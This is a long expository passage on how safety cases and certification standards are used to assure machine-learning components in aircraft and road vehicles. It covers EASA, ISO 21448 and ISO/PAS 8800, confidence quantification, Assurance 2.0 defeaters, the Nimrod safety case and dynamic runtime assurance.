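Aviation authorities already certify software against objectives, as in DO-178C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to extend this approach to machine learning without lowering the level of safety. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) accepts that engineers may be unable to describe a learned component fully by refining requirements, and that its behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". EASA therefore proposes adding objectives for the data and the learning process.

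The steps in EASA's concept papers closely resemble the stages of AMLAS, from defining the component's function to verifying the model again on the aircraft's computer. But the applicant has to show that it met each objective and doesn't have to fill in an argument pattern.

The amount of evidence EASA wants depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA distinguishes four levels. Level 0 systems automate information without any link to decisions, while Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention, such as an aircraft that flies itself unsupervised. Issue 2 of the concept paper, from March 2024, gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2, in which the system assists people or acts under their oversight.

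None of this is binding yet. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026. EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025 and responds to the EU's AI Act with what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal was due in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

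Industry is writing a companion document through a joint committee that SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up in 2019. The committee first examined how existing aerospace standards fit machine learning, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It then began drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a set of guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. The seventh draft went out for open consultation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to its slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

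The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes components that stop learning before release from those that continue to learn in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. Because the roadmap is a plan, it sets no objectives for applicants to meet.

### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two international documents for road vehicles combine prescribed steps with an argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, the cart's network could run exactly as trained and still miss a crouching worker. Developers look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from those they know, and search for unknown ones. They also have to set and defend their own criteria for acceptable risk.

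ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data through its own life cycle, analyse and test the system, and then bring the evidence together in an assurance argument. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs less agreement than a full ISO standard, and ISO must convert it to one or withdraw it within six years.

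| Document | Status | Data | Training | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023; voluntary | Argue that training and test data suit the intended use | Argue that the learning process is sound | Collect field data that could contradict the safety case |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022; voluntary | Cover the scenarios and conditions that could trigger failures | Advice in an annex | Look for hazards that development missed |
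| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, 2024; voluntary | Set safety-related requirements for data sets and check them | Justify the choice of model and development measures | Detect changes and reassess the AI system |
| EASA's concept paper and NPA 2025-07 | Proposals, 2025–26 | Show how the applicant selected, labelled and protected the data, and that they are representative | Verify that the model generalises and is robust | Detect drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour |

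Companies can follow more than one standard in a single safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which covers automated driving.

### New technology against equal treatment

The main argument for safety cases is that lists of requirements take too long to write. The SAE and EUROCAE committee had been working for six years when it set the June 2026 target. Its planned report on reinforcement learning, which EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists with a target of June 2027, will only analyse the gaps. Teams that use reinforcement learning can already build a safety argument with AMLAS-RL.

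Defenders of lists can reply that the delay reflects disagreement over what evidence is enough. If manufacturers, authorities and academics can't agree on that, the assessors of a single application probably shouldn't decide it alone. Applicants who know the objectives in advance can also plan the work and its cost, and their competitors have to meet the same objectives. With a safety case, one assessor might accept the cart's 400 clean crossings while another demands 3,000.

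Unequal treatment is a bigger problem when countries accept each other's approvals, because a manufacturer has a reason to take its case to the least demanding country. During the drafting of the UN Regulation, Britain's representative told Switzerland that a provision on the competencies of approval authorities applied only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that accept it. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance on interpretation and evidence that UN working groups are drafting to make authorities apply the rules more consistently. China told the drafting group that its national regulation adds more detailed provisions to the UN text.

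But a list of objectives for machine learning is less predictable than one for ordinary software. An assessor can check whether tests ran every line of a program, but whether pictures are representative depends on where the aircraft will fly and what its camera will see, so the applicant has to argue the point. The stop-sign team could have met its completeness requirement with a single picture of each combination of conditions, so an objective like that protects people only if the assessor examines the applicant's reasoning.

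Both approaches need a good argument and a competent judge. In practice, they differ mostly in whether a committee or the developer decides which topics the argument must cover. A committee is the better choice for known problems, because a developer under pressure may leave out the awkward ones. For new technology, the developer may be the only one who knows enough to identify the topics. This favours a required minimum list of topics, with a safety case for whatever the list doesn't cover, which is close to what the EU's vehicle rules already require.

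### Who checks the case, and what they can see

UL 4600 provides for both self-assessment and independent assessment, but because the standard is voluntary, the assessor has no power to keep a vehicle off the road. Approval authorities do have that power. In Great Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency will handle both type approval and authorisation. It is independent of the manufacturer, but an applicant won't get a second opinion from a different body. After release, a regulator monitors vehicles in use, and inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame.

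Authorities can usually see a safety case even when it is kept confidential from competitors and the public. Under UN Regulation 157, the manufacturer gives the authority a formal package of documents and keeps its most sensitive analyses on its own premises, where assessors can inspect them. The new Global Technical Regulation lets authorities require demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley. British law allows companies to be prosecuted for misleading regulators about safety.

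Assessors who have access to the evidence may still be unable to judge it. In a short visit, they can follow the argument and sample some labels, but they can't recheck a million images or repeat the training. EASA advises authorities to consider what expertise and audit access they need, which evidence they can review themselves, and which may need independent assessment.

The public will see much less. Britain's planned register will list each authorisation and name the company responsible for the vehicle, which won't be enough for an outside engineer to check the safety case. The government has asked what else the register should include.

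Some approvals of complete driving systems are public. In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives in slow motorway traffic, under UN Regulation 157. Such an approval covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how the authority judged any neural network inside it. For aviation, EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, proposals and research, but no approved safety-critical learned component. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because the paper was meant to describe EASA's approach, not to catalogue approvals.

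## When an argument justifies confidence

An assessor who can see the whole safety case still has to decide how much to believe it. She needs to distinguish whether a claim is true, how well the evidence supports it, and how confident she is in it. The claim "The cart's network misses at most 1 person in 1,000" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Its support is how strongly the evidence favours it over the alternatives. Her confidence is how strongly she believes it, and people are often confident in claims that have hardly any support.

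Suppose, for simplicity, that the network's miss rate can only be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The chance of 400 crossings without a miss is 67% at the lower rate and 1.8% at the higher, so the trials favour the lower rate by a factor of 37. An assessor who began with no preference should be 97% confident in the lower rate. One who gave it a 10% chance at the start, perhaps because similar networks had failed elsewhere, should be only 81% confident. Both have read the evidence correctly, but both may still be wrong if the trials left out crouching workers.

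### A probability for a taxiing aircraft

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculate confidence while the machine is moving. Their example is an unmanned aircraft whose controller, like TaxiNet's, steers by a neural network's estimates of offset and heading. The claim is that the nose wheel is within 2 metres of the runway's centreline. They call the probability of this, given what the system has observed, an assurance measure:

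Pr(|true offset| < 2 m)

The aircraft can't observe its true offset, so a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities from one moment to the next, estimates it. The model divides the runway's width into nine strips, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline. It uses the aircraft's probable position a moment ago and the neural network's estimates at that time to calculate where the controller has probably steered. A set of 280 decision trees also gives each strip a probability based on the current image. If a monitor flags the image as unfamiliar, the model relies less on that image. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven inner strips.

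In one simulated run, the measure was about 95%. This is the model's degree of belief at one moment, and it deserves trust only if the aircraft is within 2 metres about 95% of the time when the model gives that figure. In a simpler test, Asaadi and colleagues rejected the claim whenever the model estimated the chance of being outside the limit at 30% or more, and compared the result with the aircraft's true position. They chose 30% with their industrial partners, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often. The model's error rates were zero, to the precision reported, in three test conditions and between 1% and 20% in two harder ones.

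The 30% rule has a weakness when the model's inputs are unlike the data used to build it. The model then spreads its probability evenly, which Asaadi and colleagues consider an advantage. But if each of the nine strips gets an equal share, the seven inner ones add up to 78%. The chance of being outside the limit is then only 22%, so the rule accepts the claim, even though the two outer strips are far wider and would cover 87% of a 30-metre-wide runway. A developer who used this rule should make sure that ignorance of the aircraft's position counts as a reason to stop.

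Anyone with the simulator can check the measure against true positions, which is its main strength. Most claims in a safety case can't be checked this way, since no instrument records, for example, whether the team has found every hazard.

### Combining two claims

Assessors have to rely on judgement for claims like these, and several researchers have proposed ways to combine such judgements numerically. The depot cart's argument had two supporting claims: the network reports anyone visible at 6 metres, and the cart stops within 4 metres of a report. An assessor might have 0.95 confidence that each claim is true, which doesn't mean that the network detects 95% of people.

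If the two claims are independent, her confidence that both are true should be 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If they are not, it can lie anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on how much her doubts about the two claims overlap. It is 0.90 if the claims could never be false together, because her 0.05 of doubt about each then adds up to 0.10. It is 0.95 if they would be false in exactly the same circumstances, for example because a wet floor both causes camera errors and lengthens the stopping distance.

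That range is narrow, but it widens quickly as claims are added. For 20 claims at 0.95 each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.36 if they are independent. Without assuming independence, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

This arithmetic doesn't address whether the two claims are enough. They don't cover a worker who steps out from behind a rack, so the assessor can be 90% confident in everything the developer wrote and still have no good reason to believe that the cart won't strike anyone.

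### Calculations that hide bad evidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory, which treats uncertainty separately from disbelief, or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reran the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the methods and had no suitable example to work from for the other three.

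One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards, with good evidence about each, and the method gives a score of 0.80 for the claim that the developers have dealt with them all. When they replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. With another method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 89% to 86%.

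A method that behaves like this is dangerous, because people can use a respectable total as an excuse not to investigate a failed test. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the proposers hadn't shown their methods to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They don't claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. One of the nine methods was an earlier one by Denney, Pai and a third author. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods rely on subjective data and are hard to validate, which is partly why they modelled the aircraft instead of the argument.

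### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed that the assessor should first examine the logic of the argument, then look for reasons to doubt it, and calculate probabilities last, if at all.

The logic should be deductive wherever possible, as Rushby had already suggested in 2015. A developer who can't avoid a weaker step has to mark and justify it. The conditions that make a step valid go into a separate "sideclaim". For the cart, the sideclaim would have to be that nobody can come into view less than 6 metres ahead, and writing that down would probably make someone think of the racks.

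Reasons for doubt are called defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a video of the cart hitting somebody. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it to be false, such as the discovery that the same three people made all 400 trial crossings. The developer must answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, and record it either way.

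An assurance argument is finished when it is indefeasible, which *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines as "no credible new information would change the assessment". A doubt may remain only if its risk is negligible, or if it is minor and there are few enough like it. In the paper's example, ten unresolved warnings from a program-checking tool might be acceptable, but a hundred would not.

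Indefeasibility is a demanding standard for a learned component because somebody can nearly always find another picture that the component gets wrong. The wording of the claim therefore matters. A claim that the network detects at least 99% of people in specified conditions can survive one new failure, while a claim that it detects everyone cannot. Even then, nobody can prove that no important information remains to be found. In practice, meeting the standard means continuing to look for such information, and the assessor still has to decide when the search has gone on long enough.

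### The reply on numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this order of work avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. An assessor would never accept a claim whose evidence is almost entirely unfavourable, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated an average. They also multiply by confidence in the sideclaim. In the hazard-list example, 90% confidence in the other claims and 85% in the completeness of the list give 76.5%, which is more sensible than 89%.

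They no longer recommend multiplying the confidences in all the supporting claims as a general rule, because the right formula depends on how the claims relate. With confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, their formulas give results from 0.55 to 0.997. The lowest figure applies when all three claims must be true and the assessor knows nothing about how they depend on each other. The highest applies when the claims are independent lines of support for the same conclusion. An assessor who mistakes one situation for the other will get a badly wrong result, even if she chose the three confidences carefully.

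One of their own examples also gives an odd result, in which more favourable evidence lowers confidence. Testing makes an assessor 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code makes her 90% confident of this. If the two methods fail independently, her combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, her confidence that the methods really are independent and different enough, and get 89.5%. They remark that the second method adds little here, but the result is lower than the 95% she had from testing alone.

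The multiplication gives the conclusion no support when the sideclaim is false. That is acceptable for a cautious lower limit but not for a best estimate. If testing alone would still justify 95% confidence when the sideclaim is false, the combined figure should be about 99%.

So the reply deals with the worst of the published counterexamples, mostly by relying on the assessor to reject bad arguments first. Graydon and Holloway asked for evidence that ordinary assessors get trustworthy results, and the reply doesn't supply it. Bloomfield and Rushby make modest claims for the numbers, recommending them for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth its cost. They don't say how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tries Assurance 2.0 on a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that practitioners have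 to set their own thresholds.

### A defeater and its answer

Test results from the taxiing aircraft illustrate a defeater. The aircraft's safety case might include the claim that whenever the aircraft is more than 2 metres off the centreline, the neural network's estimate shows it. The developers trained this version of the network in clear weather. Asaadi and colleagues tested both the network and their probability model in two new conditions.

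| Test conditions | Violations shown by the network | Violations flagged by the model | False alarms by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |

The overcast result is a strong rebutting defeater, because the network nearly always placed the aircraft inside the limit when it was actually outside.

The developer could not answer this by narrowing the claim to clear weather, because the network showed only a fifth of the violations on a clear day shortly before noon (second row).

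It is better to add the probability model as a monitor and change the claim to "the network or the monitor shows it". This largely deals with the overcast case but causes false alarms in a fifth of the situations where the aircraft was within the limit. On the clear day, the monitor still missed a fifth of the violations, and the network may have missed the same ones, so the developer has to drop "whenever" from the claim. The developer can claim a detection rate of at least 80% in the tested conditions and show that the aircraft is safe despite the undetected violations, or forbid taxiing around midday until a retrained network does better.

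The new claim also has an undercutting defeater. The researchers used simulated images to build and test the monitor, so the results may not carry over to a real runway with worn paint or a camera with a dirty lens. To answer this, the developer would need recordings from a real aircraft whose position was measured by some other means. The defeater stays open until those recordings exist, and the case is unfinished because the risk it poses is not negligible.

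The revised claim is weaker than the original, but an assessor has much better reason to believe it. Because the case records more than the final claim, she can also see which answers the developer tried and why they failed.

### The Nimrod safety case

The developer in this example was honest enough to record the overcast result. The main objection to safety cases is that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and be less likely to notice evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has made this objection for years. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, draws on experience of writing safety cases to agree that an author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe, but questions whether that intention amounts to bias.

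The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The actual safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

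The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what went wrong. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these hazards was the hot-air duct that ignited the fuel. BAE didn't tell its customer how much was unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. People generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

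Critics are right that the safety case did harm here, since it gave people a document to point to. *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, a statement from the MIT Energy Initiative, calls this a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. But BAE's reports included the unfinished hazards, so part of the failure was that people didn't read them. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft only in 2002, so the earlier system had also missed the flaws for decades.

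Independent review, one of several remedies offered by defenders of assurance cases, helps only if the reviewer has the time and the duty to examine the evidence. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but the adviser made no difference. A simple safeguard would be to make reviewers record which documents they read and what they objected to.

**Recorded counter-evidence** is the remedy built into Assurance 2.0. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the active search for defeaters as a way to reduce confirmation bias. But developers may write defeaters they already know how to answer. A list of doubts that arose in other projects would make this harder. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) provides such a list, based on published safety cases, but its usefulness to engineers has not been tested.

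**A duty to argue the opposite** goes further by requiring somebody to write a counter-case, an argument that the system is not safe, and requiring the developer to answer it. NCC Group (2024), the company that now includes Adelard, defines an assurance case as an argument that a system is adequately dependable "(or not)". Haddon-Cave made a similar point by recommending the name "Risk Cases", though a new name alone would achieve little. The duty to write and answer a counter-case is probably the strongest remedy, provided the people who write it have access to the test data and don't report to the manager who needs the approval.

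Wilkinson, a risk consultant who wrote a reply to Leveson, adds that regulators often keep prescriptive rules alongside safety cases.

### What experiments have shown

These remedies are all plausible, but little experimental evidence supports them, or assurance cases in general. Sujan (2016) cites Leveson and others who complain of a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators. *Safety Cases*, a paper by safety-case researchers, still treats it as an open question which research methods could provide that evidence.

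Graydon and Holloway found one experiment and one survey on the twelve methods of calculating confidence. Cyra and Górski, who devised one of the methods, ran the experiment with 31 master's students in three groups, each given a different kind of argument step. The students used a five-point scale to rate how strongly the premises supported a conclusion, and later rated the same steps again. Depending on the kind of step, their second ratings typically differed from their first by 0.62 to 1.03 points and from the method's results by 0.66 to 1.10 points.

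The method therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with themselves. This is respectable for a formula meant to imitate human judgement, but the researchers had set its parameters using the same students' answers, and the agreement doesn't show that the students were right. The comparison also shows how unreliable the inputs may be, since adjacent levels of confidence on the scale are a full point apart.

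For the survey, Nair and colleagues presented another method to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence and eight were neutral, but nobody measured whether it did.

Neither study compared engineers who had an assurance case with engineers who didn't, so neither can show whether assurance cases make systems safer or improve assessors' judgment. Accident rates would be a poor test because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. An experiment on reviewers would be much easier. Researchers could plant a serious fault in the evidence for one system, give that evidence to all the reviewers, and also give half of them an explicit argument. If the argument raised the share who found the fault from 50% to 70%, a study with about 90 reviewers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The same design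 could test whether a counter-case helps.

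## Keeping the case valid during operation

An assessor judges a safety case on evidence that the developer collected before release. After she approves the depot cart, low sun may start to come through the loading door, the manager may raise the speed limit, and the developer may retrain the network. In a dynamic assurance case, people or software re-evaluate parts of the argument using data from the operating system. "Dynamic" can refer to three activities:

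- estimating risk from moment to moment, so that the cart can slow down or stop
- checking over weeks or months whether the argument's assumptions still match the operating data
- revising the argument after somebody changes the system, its requirements or its surroundings

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) separates the first of these, which happens during a mission, from updating the risk assessment between missions. One trip may be enough to show that the sun is dazzling the camera, but it takes many trips to show that a brake works less often than its developers claimed.

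### Estimating risk with a bow-tie diagram

ReSonAte, a tool from Vanderbilt University, estimates how often an accident would happen if current conditions continued. It uses a bow-tie diagram, a common aid to hazard analysis. The diagram has threats on the left, a top event (the moment when the system loses control of the hazard) in the middle, and consequences on the right. Barriers on the left should prevent the top event, and barriers on the right should stop it from causing harm.

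To demonstrate the tool, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, analyse a simulated car. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road (T₁) and other vehicles in the car's path (T₂). The top event is that the car approaches one of them too fast. A neural network that plans the car's path and speed is the barrier against both threats (B₁ and B₂). If it fails, a radar-triggered emergency brake (B₃) is the last barrier before a collision (C). The collision rate is:

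R(C|s) = [R(T₁|s) × (1 − P(B₁|s)) + R(T₂|s) × (1 − P(B₂|s))] × (1 − P(B₃|s))

R is the rate of an event and P is the probability that a barrier works. Both depend on the current state s, which consists of the surroundings, any failed components and the outputs of the runtime monitors. At a collision rate of λ, the chance of at least one collision in time t is 1 − e^(−λt).

The following figures for the depot cart are invented. Each hour, 20 people and 4 forklifts get in its way. The learned controller should slow the cart in time, and a laser-triggered brake acts if it doesn't.

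| Conditions | Controller fails for a person | Controller fails for a forklift | Laser brake fails | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.0004 |
| Low sun | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.022 |
| Low sun and dust | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.44 |

In clear conditions, the collision rate is (20 × 0.001 + 4 × 0.005) × 0.01 = 0.0004 an hour, or one collision in 2,500 hours. Low sun makes the rate 55 times higher. With dust as well, the chance of a collision in the next hour is 36%. If the safety case allows at most 0.001 collisions an hour, low sun alone is enough to make the claim about remaining risk false. Hartsell and colleagues would then have the vehicle take a simple safe action, such as stopping.

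The equation assumes that the barriers fail independently in any given state. If low sun weakens two barriers and a monitor reports it, both probabilities change, so the estimate accounts for this shared cause. But a shared cause that no monitor reports will make the estimate too low.

### Where the probabilities come from

Hartsell and colleagues estimate the barrier probabilities from simulations in which only one threat can occur. If a barrier fails in k of n runs under a given condition, they take its failure probability under that condition to be (k + 1)/(n + 2). A barrier that never failed in 300 runs would have an estimated failure probability of 1 in 302.

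They used 300 runs for the network's response to other vehicles. The response's success depends on seven monitor outputs, from blur and blockage detectors on three cameras and a conformal monitor. Because 300 runs can't cover every combination, they measured the effect of each output separately and combined the results by assuming independence. This can give badly wrong estimates. For example, if a barrier works 80% of the time overall and 95% of the time under each of two conditions, the assumptions imply that it works 0.95 × 0.95 / 0.8 = 113% of the time when both apply. A developer should test the most important combinations directly.

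To validate ReSonAte, the team ran 608 simulations with varied weather and camera faults, in which the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. They compared ReSonAte's changing estimates with a constant estimate at that average rate, using the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gave more probability to what happened. It was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the constant rate. Over 608 runs, this difference is strong evidence that the estimates are informative, but on average ReSonAte gave the observed number of collisions in each run only about 5% more probability. ReSonAte also tended to overestimate when it predicted more than one collision a minute.

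In Hartsell and colleagues' experiment, the car crashed every 72 seconds, far too often for a regulator to approve it. They acknowledge that collisions would be rare in a finished product and that ordinary random simulations would seldom produce them. The experiment therefore can't show whether ReSonAte would distinguish one collision in 10,000 hours from one in a million hours, as a real safety case would require.

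The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it relies on increased the processing time for each step from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels almost 3 metres in 0.217 seconds.

The team also tried ReSonAte on a simulated underwater vehicle. When one thruster's efficiency fell to 60%, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. It dropped to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. These results were preliminary, and the team was still checking the estimates against more runs.

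### Deciding whether to trust the learned component

Stopping is a crude response, and some vehicles can't stop safely. In *MoDALAS*, Langford, Chan and colleagues propose that the system should change its behaviour when a learned component can't be trusted. It uses a goal model, which breaks an objective into smaller goals that software can evaluate during operation. If the model shows that the component can't be expected to meet its objectives in the current conditions, the system adapts. The depot cart, for example, might ignore its camera and continue at walking pace using the laser scanner.

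The aim is to use learned components only in conditions similar to those in which developers validated them. This restriction does little to prevent failures in familiar conditions, such as failing to detect a crouching worker in good light.

### Checking assumptions against operating data

Risk can also rise gradually, with no single moment when the vehicle should stop. Suppose an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner, so operators let a self-taxiing aircraft stray further before its backup takes over from the neural network. Nothing bad happens, so they relax another protection. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift and propose detecting it with safety performance indicators.

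An indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure, as in "no more than one aircraft leaves the side of the runway in a million taxi operations". Denney and Pai link each indicator to the claims, assumptions or barriers it concerns, so a reviewer can see which parts of the argument a bad result affects.

Denney and Pai's illustrative example is an aircraft that taxis at dusk on a wet runway. One barrier disconnects the neural network when its position estimates go wrong. The barrier works in 24 of 32 tests before release, or 75%. After operators relax it, it fails in four of ten taxi operations, while the indicator allows two. Combining the test and operational results gives a success rate of (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 71%. They also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured from 5% to 6.7%.

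The estimated probability of leaving the runway then increases from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. Dividing the new figure by the old gives a risk ratio of 1.49. The ratio shows the increase, while the official risk category is still "low". If operators also let the aircraft brake later, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000 and exceeds the approved target, possibly before any aircraft has left the runway.

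The metric continues to count failures against the original requirement after operators relax it. Otherwise, relaxing a barrier would improve its record.

Ten operations are too few for this indicator, though, and the apparent rise in risk could easily be chance. A barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would break the limit in 47% of samples of ten operations and fail four or more times in 22% of them. Denney and Pai's prototype uses only average values, but they plan to include the uncertainty.

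The example is also inconsistent about how often the barrier was needed. It treats all ten operations as tests of the barrier, but assumes that obscured markings made the barrier necessary in only four. Either the markings were obscured in all ten operations, which is more often than the calculation assumes, or the barrier was needed only four times and failed every time. Either correction would raise the risk above the published figure.

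### What triggers a review

To choose what to monitor, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, go through the safety case and ask what could happen in service to undermine each part of it. For a car's object detector, their triggers include:

- The fleet misses more pedestrians per 1,000 miles than it did in testing, by a margin of over 10%.
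- The camera images fall outside the range of the test images.
- More than six months have passed since anyone calibrated the camera.
- The car is running a version of the software that nobody has approved.

A trigger starts an assessment of which claims are in doubt. The people responsible must then either rebut the doubt in writing, for instance by showing that another sensor detected the missed pedestrians, or act on it. They might lower the speed limit, keep vehicles out of one area or ground the fleet. They may also find that they set the trigger wrongly.

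The trigger for missed pedestrians is hard to use because a detector has no record of the people it missed. The operator needs a second sensor, or staff who review recordings, to find them. Even then, if a fleet's expected number of misses is 100, the count will exceed 110 by chance about one time in seven.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) suggests that if the estimated accident rate rises but stays within the approved target, the operator can strengthen a barrier or accept the extra risk. If the rate exceeds the target, the paper suggests that the operator stop using the system and reassess the design.

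In AdvoCATE, NASA's assurance-case editor, they also use monitored data to colour the argument's goals green, orange or red. The more permissive of their two rules for red goals assigns no colour to a goal with one red subgoal and one green subgoal. The strict rule makes it red, which is correct because the goal depends on both.

### Monitors on a NASA rover

*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues) applies part of this approach to Troupe, a NASA project to develop a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. The rovers run on core Flight System, NASA's reusable flight software. One hazard is that a rover misjudges its position. A filter smooths its noisy position readings, and two controls are supposed to catch 99% of large errors before they reach the filter.

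The team wrote requirements for the rover in a restricted form of English, and software tools translated them into monitors. One monitor looks for impossible changes in position. Another checks that if the quality of the position signal becomes critical, it recovers within a second. The rover sends the results to the ground station, which displays them to operators.

In a short test, the team left one rover on a table, moved it by hand and put it back. The first monitor reported violations when the position and speed readings were unreasonable. Averaging the readings removed some brief false alarms, but the averaged signal had dropouts. The test showed that the monitors worked on the rover and that their results reached the ground station. To check the 99% figure, the team would have had to count all the large errors, including any that the controls missed. The team had yet to feed data from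 the ground station back into the assurance case, so a person had to work out what a violation meant for the argument.

### Regenerating the argument after a change

When developers change the system, they may have to revise the argument itself. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for revising it throughout the system's life. Tags on each claim would record the models, monitors and evidence it depends on, and the effort needed to renew that evidence. After a change, the tags would help engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They would then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, starting with those that are most important or need the least effort.

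So far, the team has built only the design-time part. It includes a plugin for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a mathematical model of a system. An engineer lists the properties to check in a file. Each time she saves it, the plugin runs PRISM and writes a new GSN argument, with a subgoal for each property and PRISM's result as the evidence. The plugin watches only the property files, so saving a changed model doesn't update the argument. Engineers also have to add the tags by hand after the plugin generates the argument.

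The robot in the case study patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. A second verification tool showed that the robot's safety controller is deterministic and can't get stuck. The PRISM model gives each move a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone, so the risk over four moves is about 4%. The robot has no learned component, and Abeywickrama and colleagues leave adding one to future work.

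The example also contains a mistake that automatic regeneration wouldn't fix. One property is meant to guarantee that the robot always slows down when it encounters warning-level radiation, but as written, it requires every mission to encounter warning-level radiation while the robot is in its slower mode. Each reading has only about an 8% chance of being at the warning level, so most missions don't meet this requirement, and the property is false however well the robot reacts.

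A correctly written property would reveal that the published model wrongly allows the robot to move on before the safety controller reacts. If the next reading is safe, the robot never slows down. The plugin can keep the argument consistent with PRISM's results, but an engineer still has to check that the meaning of each property matches its claim.

### Was the original case wrong?

Denney and colleagues describe a traditional objection that an argument was invalid from the start if it needs updating after operation begins. The objection holds for some updates. If the cart's network could never reliably detect crouching workers, the original claim was false when the assessor approved it. The developer should then find out why the review missed the problem and which other claims rely on the same evidence.

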